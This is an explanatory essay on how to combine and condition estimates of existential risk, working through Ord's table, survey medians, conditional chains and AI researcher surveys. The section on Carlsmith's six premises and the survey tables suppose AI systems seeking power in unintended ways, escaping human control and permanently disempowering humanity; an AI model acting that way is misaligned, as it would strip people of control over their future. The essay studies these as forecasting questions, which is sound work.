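Over long periods, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on how much credence somebody gives to very low rates. In the Stern example, lowering the credence in the one-in-a-million rate from 10% to 1% reduces the chance of surviving 10,000 years from almost 10% to about 1%, even though the mean annual rate hardly changes.

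Beta priors with the same mean can also give different chances of survival. With a mean of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 57% if the shape parameter a is 0.5 and 40% if it is 5. Over 10,000 years, the chances are 7% and about 1 in 4 million. A forecaster who says only that the risk is 1% a year could hold either prior, and a few decades of data would provide little evidence about which is better.

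A commenter's question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, concerns a model in which the risk never drops below a fixed floor. If that floor is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving a further million years is about 10^−43. Giving 1% credence to a permanent rate of one in a billion a year would raise that chance to about 1%. Weitzman found a similar sensitivity in a paper on climate damages, where even an infinitesimal probability of a near-zero discount rate can make the expected loss very large.

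### Rates that vary independently

Uncertainty lowers the cumulative risk only if the unknown rate persists from year to year. Suppose instead that a fresh coin toss each year decides whether that year's risk is 1% or 0.01%. Surviving one year then provides no information about the next year's risk, and every year has the same 0.505% chance of catastrophe. Compounding this mean rate is correct and gives a 40% risk over a century.

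If the coin toss happens every 25 years instead, the risk is 38%, between the 32% for a permanent rate and the 40% for one that changes every year. Weitzman recognised a similar limit for discount rates that tend to return to an average. If they return very slowly, the lowest rate can dominate for centuries, but not for the millennia after that.

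## Combining separate hazards into a total

Suppose humanity faces two unrelated hazards, each with a constant rate of 1% a year. Their combined rate is 2% a year, because over a short enough interval the chance that both strike is negligible, so the chance that at least one strikes is the sum of the two. Over a century, the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. The probabilities for the whole century can't be added, because each hazard alone would have a 63% chance of striking, and the sum would be 126%.

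Adding the two hazards' probabilities for the century overstates the total risk because it double-counts futures in which both would strike. Hazard rates can be added because each applies only while no catastrophe has happened. This holds at every moment even if the rates change over time, so the areas under the two hazard curves can be added too.

### The independence formula and its limits

Humanity gets through a century only if it avoids every hazard. Hazards are independent if knowing that one of them would strike does not change the chance that another would. In that case the survival probabilities multiply:

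total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If one hazard would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe during the century if it were the only hazard, and another would have a 20% chance on the same basis, the total risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Adding the two chances gives 50%, which is 6 points too high because it counts twice the chance that both would strike (30% × 20%).

If a 20% hazard and a 30% hazard are related, the chance that both strike can be larger or smaller than the 6% it would be if they were independent. It can't exceed 20%, the risk from the smaller hazard. If the larger hazard strikes in every future where the smaller one does, the total risk is only 30%. If the two never strike in the same future, the total is 50%. For any number of hazards, however they are related, the total is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of all the risks (or 100%,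 if the sum is larger).

Positive correlation moves the total towards the lower limit. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well or badly governed, and each of two hazards has a risk of 5% in the well-governed world and 35% in the badly governed one. Each hazard's average risk is 20%, so the independence formula would give a total of 36%. Applying the formula within each world instead gives 9.75% and 57.75%, which average to 34%. The total is lower because, with each average risk fixed at 20%, concentrating the danger in the same futures leaves more futures with no catastrophe. Bad government is still a reason for pessimism, because it raises each risk.

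Uncertainty about recovery can create the same kind of correlation. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, consider the aftermath of a global catastrophe the largest area of uncertainty in the field. Nuclear war, an asteroid or a supervolcano could each block sunlight and ruin harvests. If survivors could not rebuild after one of these disasters, they probably could not rebuild after the others. Someone unsure how well people would recover should therefore treat the three existential risks as positively correlated, even if the disasters occur independently.

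Negative correlation between hazards moves the total risk towards the sum of the separate risks. Baum and Barrett point out that a superintelligence (an AI much more intelligent than humans) might cause a catastrophe, but one with safe goals might prevent other catastrophes. If it did, pandemics would end civilisation mostly in futures where nobody had built a superintelligence, and where a superintelligence therefore could not end it.

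### Competing risks

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until death or failure, different causes of death are called competing risks. A woman who dies in a car crash at 65 can't die of a heart attack at 75. A woman's chance of dying of heart disease by 80 is therefore lower than it would be if nothing else could kill her.

The difference is large when the risks are large. Take two independent hazards, A and B, each with a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century if it were the only one. There are four equally likely kinds of future:

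- neither hazard would strike (25%)
- only A would strike (25%)
- only B would strike (25%)
- both would strike (25%)

The total risk is 75%. If A and B have the same hazard rate throughout the century, A comes first in half of the futures where both would strike. The chance that A strikes first is therefore 25% (only A would strike) plus 12.5% (both would strike, and A comes first), or 37.5%, and the same is true of B. These two chances add up to the total because exactly one of the hazards strikes first in every future with a catastrophe.

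Removing A lowers the total by only 25 points, from 75% to 50%. It prevents catastrophe only in the futures where A alone would strike. In another 12.5% of futures, A would strike first, but B would still strike later in the century if A were removed. Removing B instead would also lower the total by 25 points, but removing both would lower it by 75.

If both rates are constant, the chance that A strikes first is:

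total risk × (rate of A) ÷ (rate of A + rate of B)

A hazard's chance of striking first depends on timing. If A could strike only in the first half of the century and B only in the second, each with the same 50% risk, A would strike first in 50% of futures and B in 25%. The total risk would still be 75%, and removing either hazard would still lower it by 25 percentage points.

Each person dies only once, so a register of deaths shows how often each cause killed before any other did. Estimating how often a cause would have killed if it were the only one requires an assumption about how the causes are correlated.

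Removing a larger hazard can also lower the total by more than its relative size suggests. Independent hazards of 80% and 20% give a total risk of 84%. Removing the smaller one lowers the total by 4 percentage points and removing the larger one lowers it by 64, so a hazard four times as likely makes sixteen times as much difference. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four writers wrote to find faults in Ord's chapter on the overall landscape of risk, judged his mathematics of combining risks "very solid" and praised him for highlighting its counterintuitive results. Ord notes in an appendix that such effects make little difference when all the risks are small.

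According to *A critique of The Precipice*, Ord defines a problem's importance as the value of solving it, and says that for an existential risk this is usually "the amount it contributes to total" risk. In the example of two 50% hazards, that amount could be 50, 37.5 or 25 percentage points. Eliminating one hazard would lower the total by 25 points, so 25 is the figure that matches the value of solving the problem.

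### The rows of Ord's table

Ord gives a table of estimates for separate hazards alongside his total of 1 in 6. All are for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, and Aird (2020) lists most of them in a database of published figures. The last column assumes that the hazards are independent.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | As a percentage | Fall in the total without this hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
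| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% | 9.1 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 2.8 points |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-caused) risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 2.8 points |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | 1.7 points |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
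| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.008 points |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.008 points |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00008 points |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | almost nothing |

Ord also gives totals of 1 in 10,000 for natural risks, 1 in 6 for anthropogenic risks and 1 in 6 for all risks combined. His natural risks are eruptions, impacts and stellar explosions. He excludes "naturally" arising pandemics because modern travel and medicine have changed how diseases spread.

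The rows add up to 19.0%, or about 1 in 5.3. The independence formula gives 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6. Ord's stated total is 16.7%.

Any probability between 15.4% and 18.2% rounds to 1 in 6 in whole-number odds. The independent combination falls in that range and the plain sum does not, so the table fits the assumption that the hazards are independent. It doesn't prove that Ord assumed this, because the rows are rounded too. If he actually put the risk from AI at 8.7%, combining the hazards independently would give exactly 1 in 6, but if he put it at 7.7%, adding them would give that total. Both figures have the same order of magnitude as the table's 1 in 10 for AI.

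The table also doesn't specify whether each row is the chance that the hazard would strike if it were the only one or the chance that it strikes before any other. In *Critical review of The Precipice*, Fodor (2020) takes Ord to attribute about ten of the seventeen percentage points to unaligned AI, which treats the 1 in 10 as the chance that AI strikes first. On that reading, the unrounded rows would have to add up to the total exactly. If 10% is instead the chance that AI would strike if it were the only hazard, and the rates of all the hazards stay in proportion over the century, the chance that it strikes first is 9.6%. The difference is tiny compared with Ord's own margin of error.

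Correlation between the hazards can't change the total much either. The total for these rows must be between 10%, the figure for AI alone, and 19.0%.

Adding the rows also assumes that every catastrophe is about equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an EA Forum encyclopaedia entry, defends this as a reasonable approximation because extinction and permanent collapse differ little in value when compared with a future in which humanity achieves its potential. It gives two exceptions. A catastrophe that created astronomical suffering would be much worse than extinction. Some hazards may also be more likely in worlds with unusually high potential. AI, for example, could help humanity achieve more as well as endanger it. A total risk doesn't account for the extra suffering or the potential benefits.

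### What rounding does to a total

Errors in the largest row can change the total far more than errors in the small rows. Assuming independence, varying the nuclear row by Ord's margin of a factor of 3 in either direction gives a total between 17.8% and 18.0%, while varying the AI row by the same factor gives a total between 12% and 36%. Dividing every row by 3 gives a total of 6%, and multiplying every row by 3 gives 47%.

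The asteroid row has the best evidence, but the risk is so small that refining the estimate adds almost nothing to the precision of the total. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* reports that Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Replacing Ord's 1 in a million with Salotti's figure would cut the row by a factor of 300 and the total by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

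A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong has the same problem in a more extreme form. Aird quotes its estimates of the chance that various hazards will kill everyone or cause a collapse without recovery within a hundred years. The estimates for nuclear war, climate change and nanotechnology are each 0.01% or less, but the estimate for AI is 0–10%. Any total that includes all four is about as uncertain as the AI estimate alone.

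*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* suggests reading Ord's estimates as a ranking. A ranking shows that he considers engineered pandemics more dangerous than asteroids, but it can't produce a total, because the same ranking is compatible with a total of 1% or 60%. Anyone who uses his total of 1 in 6 has to trust the approximate size of his largest estimates as well as their order.

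Ord's total for natural risk also depends on rounding. His three natural rows add up to 1.01 in 10,000, which he rounds to 1 in 10,000. If both the supervolcano row and this total were exact, they would leave no room for undiscovered natural hazards. However, Ord did not rely on the sum. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his limit on natural risk, about 1 in 10,000 per century, comes from the survival record, which also covers undiscovered hazards.

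A total as high as about 1 in 3,160 still becomes 1 in 10,000 when rounded to the nearest power of ten. Undiscovered natural hazards could therefore add as much as about 2 in 10,000, twice the risk from all the listed ones, without changing Ord's natural total.

### Hazards without a name

The survival record can't put an upper bound on the risk from technologies that nobody has invented yet. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people discovered many of the known hazards only in the last hundred years, and that he saw no particular sign that the list was complete. His table therefore has a row for unforeseen anthropogenic risks, which he puts at 33 times his estimate for nuclear war. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that estimating risks one at a time leaves out the ones we are unaware of, which is a fair criticism of many lists of hazards but not of Ord's.

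Ord's row for "other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The combined risk from several hazards can't exceed the sum of their individual risks, so if these five together pose a 2% risk, at least one must pose a risk of 0.4% or more, which is four times the estimate for nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls both rows surprisingly high and offers the guess that dystopia and nanotechnology account for much of the "other" risk.

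The unforeseen and "other" rows matter most to someone who disagrees with Ord about the named hazards. According to Aird, Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Using those figures in the table lowers the independent total from 17.8% to 5.6%, and the unforeseen and "other" rows alone come to 5.3%. The substitution is not quite fair, because Fodor considered only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe and only extinction from pandemics. Still, a critic who rejects Ord's total also has to decide what to do with those two rows, which have the least evidence behind them.

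If researchers identify a new hazard after the table was made, it may already be included in Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen risks. In that case, adding a row for it without reducing the unforeseen row would count it twice.

### Catastrophes with several causes

Suppose that in 1% of futures a nuclear war destroys hospitals and food supplies, and then a pandemic prevents the survivors from ever rebuilding. Humanity would have recovered from either disaster alone, so a forecaster who considers each hazard on its own would miss these futures. A forecaster who asks how much risk would disappear without nuclear war would count the full 1%. Asking the same about pandemics would give another 1%, and adding the two answers would count these catastrophes twice.

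To get a correct sum, the forecaster has to assign each catastrophe to exactly one row. She could choose the disaster that began the sequence or the one that completed it, or she could add a row for combinations. Ord dates a catastrophe to the loss of humanity's potential, which suggests choosing the disaster that made recovery impossible. In this example that is the pandemic, if the survivors of the war would otherwise have rebuilt. All these rules give the same total, but the row for nuclear war is 1% under one rule and zero under another. Preventing the war would avert catastrophe in the same 1% of futures whichever rule she uses.

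AI makes it harder to assign each catastrophe to a single hazard because it could contribute to many of the others. If an AI system destabilised nuclear strategy and the resulting war ended civilisation, the catastrophe could reasonably count as either AI risk or nuclear risk. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore publish different estimates for each hazard.

### Factors that raise many risks at once

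Ord calls dangers that matter mainly because they make other catastrophes more likely "risk factors". He told Wiblin and colleagues that great-power war effectively poses more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. He estimates the risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%, so most of that effect must come through other risks in his table. Giving great-power war its own row would count the same catastrophes twice.

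Ord puts the direct risk from climate change at 0.1%, but removing climate change could lower the total by more than that. Asked what would happen if climate change weren't an issue for the next century, Ord guessed that its size as a risk factor was between 0.1% and 1%. It is unclear whether he meant percentage points or a share of the total risk. Aird thinks he meant percentage points, because Ord also said that climate change was "maybe a bit bigger" as a risk factor than as a direct risk. If he meant a share of the total, the reduction would be only 0.017 to 0.17 percentage points.

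A small increase in every hazard can add more to the total risk than an entire hazard does. If international tension raised every hazard rate in Ord's table by a tenth, the total, assuming independence, would rise from 17.8% to 19.4%. That increase of 1.6 points is more than five times the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Tension would not have its own row in the table, because it does not destroy anything by itself.

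Reducing a shared weakness can help in the same way. Baum and Barrett give the example of food stockpiles and alternative ways of growing food, which would help survivors of nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a volcanic winter. They recommend analysing whole systems of risks and sets of actions, partly because an action that lowers one risk may raise another. If an action lowers several risks and raises none, the exact division of the total between the rows matters less.

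### Why a group's medians may not combine

The formulas apply to the beliefs of one person. Survey reports often give the median answer to each question, and those medians may not fit together even if every participant is consistent. Suppose three experts each worry about a different hazard:

| | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C | Total, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 1% | 1% | 11.8% |
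| Second expert | 1% | 10% | 1% | 11.8% |
| Third expert | 1% | 1% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 11.8% |

Combining the three medians gives a total of 3.0%, about a quarter of each expert's own total. Medians can also overstate the total. If each expert put a different hazard at zero and the other two at 10%, all three medians would be 10% and would combine to 27%, although every expert's own total would be 19%. Averages are safer because the sum of the experts' average estimates for each hazard always equals the average of their sums.

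The 2008 Oxford survey has a gap of this kind. Aird lists its median estimates of human extinction by 2100 from seven hazards:

- superintelligent AI, 5%
- weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 5%
- the worst engineered pandemic, 2%
- nuclear wars, 1%
- the worst nanotechnology accident, 0.5%
- the worst natural pandemic, 0.05%
- nuclear terrorism, 0.03%

These add up to 13.6%, or 12.9% with the independence formula, but the median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19%. Correlation between the seven hazards can't explain the difference, because their combined risk can't exceed the sum of the separate risks. Participants may have allowed for other hazards, including unforeseen ones, or answered a question about total risk differently from questions about individual hazards. The gap could also arise, as in the table of three experts, if many participants were each especially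 worried about one hazard but disagreed about which.

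## Conditional and unconditional estimates

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI is unconditional. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he thinks there is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do. Multiplying the two gives about 10%, so someone who quotes the conditional 20% may hold the same belief about AI as someone who quotes the unconditional 10%.

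The general rule, for any event A, is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe given not A) × P(not A)

Ord's calculation is 20% × 50% + 0% × 50% = 10%. The 0% is implicit, since he leaves out any risk from AI if nobody builds something smarter than humanity. If that risk were 2%, the total would be 11%.

The unconditional estimate is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it always lies between them. It can also rank two forecasters differently than the estimate conditional on the technology arriving. A forecaster with Ord's numbers puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if the technology arrives and 10% over the century. Another who is certain that the technology will arrive, and gives it a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, has a higher estimate for the century but a lower conditional one.

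### Conditions found in practice

Most of the conditions attached to figures for existential risk are of five kinds.

| Condition | Example | Converting to an unconditional figure |
|---|---|---|
| A technology arrives by some date | Ord's 20% for AI | Multiply by the chance of arrival, then add any risk without it |
| Humanity has survived until then | The 40% risk after the first hundred years that Ord's figures imply | Multiply by the 5/6 chance of getting that far, which gives 33% |
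| Nothing else destroys or transforms the world first | Clancy's 1.43% for extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | Multiply by his 69.9% chance that nothing does, which gives 1% |
| A smaller catastrophe has already happened | An invented 1% chance that a nuclear war, if it broke out, would be an existential catastrophe | Multiply by the chance of war: if that is 10%, the result is 0.1% |
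| Policy stays as it is | Ord's "business as usual" figure of 1 in 3, discussed below | Multiply by the chance that policy stays the same, then add the risk if it changes |

The three middle rows need only one multiplication. A catastrophe can't happen after 2120 if humanity is already lost, and a nuclear war can't end civilisation if it never starts. Clancy assumes that engineered pandemics are impossible once something else has transformed the world. The first and last rows need both terms of the formula, and people often forget the second.

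### From a tenth of humanity to near-extinction

The Ragnarök series on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, forms a chain of this kind. The first question is whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within any five-year period before 2100. The next questions are about which hazard will be responsible if that happens, with options such as AI, nuclear war and engineered organisms. The last question for each hazard is whether the catastrophe will kill at least 95% of humanity.

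An example with invented numbers shows how the answers combine. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the 10% loss and fills in the rest as follows.

| Cause | Chance that it is the cause, given a 10% loss | Chance of a 95% loss, given a 10% loss from this cause | Unconditional chance of a 95% loss from this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 50% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 2% | 0.18% |
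| AI | 15% | 40% | 1.8% |
| Anything else | 5% | 2% | 0.03% |

Each figure in the last column is 30% multiplied by the two figures before it, and the column adds up to 2.6%. The forecaster attributes only 15% of the catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity to AI, but about 70% of the ones that kill nearly everyone. Someone who saw only her answer to the question about AI and a 95% loss might report that she gives AI a 40% chance of nearly wiping out humanity, when her actual figure is 1.8%.

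The chain also ends before existential catastrophe. Losing 95% of today's population would leave around 400 million people, so a forecaster needs one more conditional probability, the chance that the survivors never recover. The first link excludes dystopias in which nobody dies.

Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true. For example, if the population doesn't fall by 10% before 2100, forecasts that depend on that fall will never be tested.

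### Ord's 1 in 6 and his 1 in 3

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 assumes that humanity will respond to the risks. If people carry on mostly ignoring them, he told Wiblin and colleagues, the figure is about 1 in 3. He compared that case to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thinks humanity will probably remove one bullet, and could remove both if it made a serious effort. He expects a response because he thinks the technologies he fears most will mature over decades, with near misses that people will find impossible to ignore.

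The two figures aren't enough to determine how strong a response he has in mind. If the only alternative to business as usual were a response that cut the risk to zero, he would have to think that response 50% likely. An 80% chance of a response that cut the risk to 1 in 8 would also fit, since 80% × 12.5% + 20% × 33.3% is 16.7%.

He preferred the unconditional figure because business as usual is hard to define. It might mean that safety efforts stay at their present level or that they keep growing at their present pace, and these could lead to very different outcomes by 2120. An unconditional probability at least has a clear meaning, which is his best guess of the chance that the event happens.

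Ord's 1 in 6 already assumes a good deal of action, which matters for anyone who uses it to argue for more. An advocate who says "there is a 1 in 6 chance of disaster unless we act" understates Ord's view by half. A sceptic who accepts the 1 in 6 but halves it because governments are bound to do something counts the response twice. A government that doesn't act because it finds 1 in 6 tolerable removes one of the reasons the estimate is that low. Ord suggested in the interview that 1 in 3 should perhaps be the headline figure, since a really good response could eliminate roughly that much risk.

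The same problem affects low estimates. A commenter on Hanania's article *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasters presumably expect governments to ban or seriously restrict the technology. Citing their optimism as a reason not to regulate would then be a mistake.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If people adopted pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a low threshold by the standards of existential risk. Both sets of estimates are conditional, so combining them into an unconditional forecast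 would require an estimate of the probability that people adopt the mitigations.

Most people who give a personal estimate don't specify whether it is conditional on policy. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. A slowdown should lower Hubinger's figure if he had assumed that companies would carry on as they were, but if he had averaged over what they might do, his figure already included part of the slowdown's effect. The article's summary also changed his period to "this decade", which leaves a little over three years instead of ten.

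### Conditioning on a policy and adopting it

Comparing the risk given a policy with the risk given no policy can make a policy that reduces risk appear to increase it, or the reverse, because governments don't adopt policies at random.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe, and a treaty would halve the risk in either case:

| | Risk without a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Chance that governments sign one |
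|---|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous | 30% | 15% | 80% |
| Fairly safe | 4% | 2% | 20% |

If governments sign, there is an 80% chance that the technology is the dangerous kind, and the risk is 80% × 15% + 20% × 2%, or 12.4%. If they don't, there is an 80% chance that it is the safe kind, and the risk is 20% × 30% + 80% × 4%, or 9.2%. The treaty halves the risk for either kind of technology, but the risk is still higher given a treaty because governments are more likely to sign one when the technology is dangerous.

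A forecaster asked for "the risk if there is a treaty" could therefore imagine learning that governments had signed one, which should make her more worried about the technology, or she could hold her view of the technology fixed and imagine adding a treaty. Only the second answer measures the treaty's effect. In this example, guaranteeing a treaty would lower the risk from 17% to 8.5%.

### When a warning changes the risk

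Ord remarked that an estimate is awkward to make if it has to allow for whether people follow the advice that comes with it. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the warning looks wrong afterwards.

A toy model shows the difficulty. Suppose the risk would be 33.3% if nobody did anything, and each percentage point in a published estimate prompts enough effort to remove one point of risk. If the forecaster publishes 33.3%, people eliminate the risk, and her forecast turns out much too high. If she publishes 0%, nobody acts and the risk is 33.3%. The only figure that remains correct after she publishes it is the one where p = 33.3% − p, which is 16.7%. (The match with Ord's 1 in 6 comes from the numbers chosen for the model, and he did not derive it like this.)

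A single book rarely has that much influence, so the correction is small for most authors. It could be larger for a field that has been publishing warnings for decades. The conditional figure is easier to defend in this respect, because "one in three if we mostly ignore the danger" can still have been right after people stop ignoring it, though nobody will then be able to check.

### Carlsmith's six premises

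The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built the best-known chain of conditional estimates in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that plan with an understanding of what power would let them do. To estimate how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, he split the question into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

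| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far | Chance of catastrophe if everything down to this row is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 25% |
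| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. The last column, which is not his, restates his beliefs as conditional estimates. The risk is about 8% given that the technology arrives, and 25% given that the systems are also tempting to deploy and hard to make safe. None of these figures is the probability of extinction, because humanity could be disempowered without dying out.

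Splitting an estimate helps to locate a disagreement. Ord's overall estimate of 10% is twice Carlsmith's 5%, even though Carlsmith thought the technology was more likely to arrive (65% by 2070, against Ord's 50% over a longer period). Ord's estimate is higher because he put the risk at 20% if the technology arrives, while Carlsmith put it at 7.9%. The comparison is rough, since Ord's "more intelligent than humanity" is probably a higher bar than Carlsmith's first premise.

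In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Moderate changes to several premises can produce a rise that large. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and leaving the sixth unchanged, gives 10.4%. Moderate errors in the same direction at every step of a long chain can easily make the product wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Do long chains give low answers?

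One objection to this method is that anybody can make a risk look small by dividing it into enough steps. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%. People hesitate to assign probabilities as high as 98%, so each extra premise tends to lower the product even when it is not seriously in doubt.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump's campaign would have to get through and given him a 50% chance at each.

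Multiplying conditional probabilities is exact for any number of steps, so a long chain does not by itself make an estimate wrong. Errors arise when forecasters fail to condition each step on the earlier ones. For example, a candidate who has survived three stages that were expected to eliminate him is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be put above 50%.

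The error can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be one where each of six steps has a 90% chance, or one where each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably the first kind, and the chance of the second step rises to 82%. If that happens too, the third step has an 89% chance, and the last three have about 90% each. The product of these conditional probabilities is 27%, seventeen times the naive answer. The same effect lowers the expected hazard rate after a century of survival, but here the evidence raises the estimated risk.

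Carlsmith stated each probability as conditional on the earlier premises. It is harder to know whether he fully imagined a world in which the first four had come true before he gave the fifth 40%, and I doubt anybody can be sure of doing that. One test is to estimate the risk again from what would have to go right. A forecaster could list six things that are all necessary for humanity to keep control of AI, give each 80%, and arrive at a 74% risk. If her original chain gave a very different risk, at least one of the two contains steps she has not conditioned properly or leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's chain deliberately covers only one route and excludes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI that obeys them.

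### What surveys asked AI researchers

Unlike chains, survey questions often leave their conditions unstated. The group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as its *FAQ* explains, and published the 2024 results in September 2026. The outcome in its main questions is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", called "extinction or disempowerment" in the table.

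| Wording | Stated condition or period | Survey | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | None | 2022 | 5% | 15.7% |
| The same | None | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same | None | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | None | 2022 | 10% | 20.5% |
| The same | None | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% |
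| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | Within the next 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | High-level machine intelligence exists at some point | 2023 | 5% | 9% |

High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Adding a period of 100 years hardly changed the answers. Taken at face value, the means suggest that researchers expect nearly nine-tenths of the risk to fall within the next century, but the 1.8-point gap between them could be due to chance, given 655 answers to one wording and 1,321 to the other. Researchers who saw no period may also have assumed one of about 100 years.

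The results for the other two wordings are hard to reconcile with those for the first. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than one caused by AI advances of any kind, yet its mean estimate was higher in both years. Some respondents may have read "human inability to control" as a condition, and estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if people could not control AI. This can't be determined from the survey because no respondent saw both wordings.

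The mean in the last row is much lower, even though assuming that very capable AI exists should raise the estimate if the danger comes mainly from such AI. That question asked people to divide 100% between outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and this format evidently affected the answers more than the condition did. Subtracting one row from another therefore does not give the effect of a condition.

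The 2024 figures come from 1,580 researchers, and about a tenth of those invited responded, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median for the first wording rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Respondents favour round numbers, so a median can jump when few people change their minds. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer had, the pooled median would have been below 10%. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, which show the disagreement better than a single number.

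The Czech site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports the survey's median of 10% alongside interviews with people who have worked at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. The survey's figure differs from Nanda's in that it also covers disempowerment. The article gives no period or condition for either man's estimate.

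*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study at Harvard, adapted the first wording for an audience and inserted the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The added condition probably accounts for some of the difference, since "unimpeded" suggests AI development that nobody slows down. But its effect can't be isolated, because people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are unlikely to be typical, the surveys were more than two years apart, and the audience had to choose from ranges instead of writing a number.

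### Median dates with a condition attached

Forecasts of when a technology will arrive feed directly into P(A), and are themselves conditional. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2047 "if science continues undisrupted". A war or pandemic that halted research would break that condition, so the unconditional date is later for anyone who thinks a serious disruption possible. Portfolio reports the 2024 date, 2042, without mentioning the condition.

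The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, published a clearer example in June 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2100, with AGI defined as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050, conditional on arrival before 2100.

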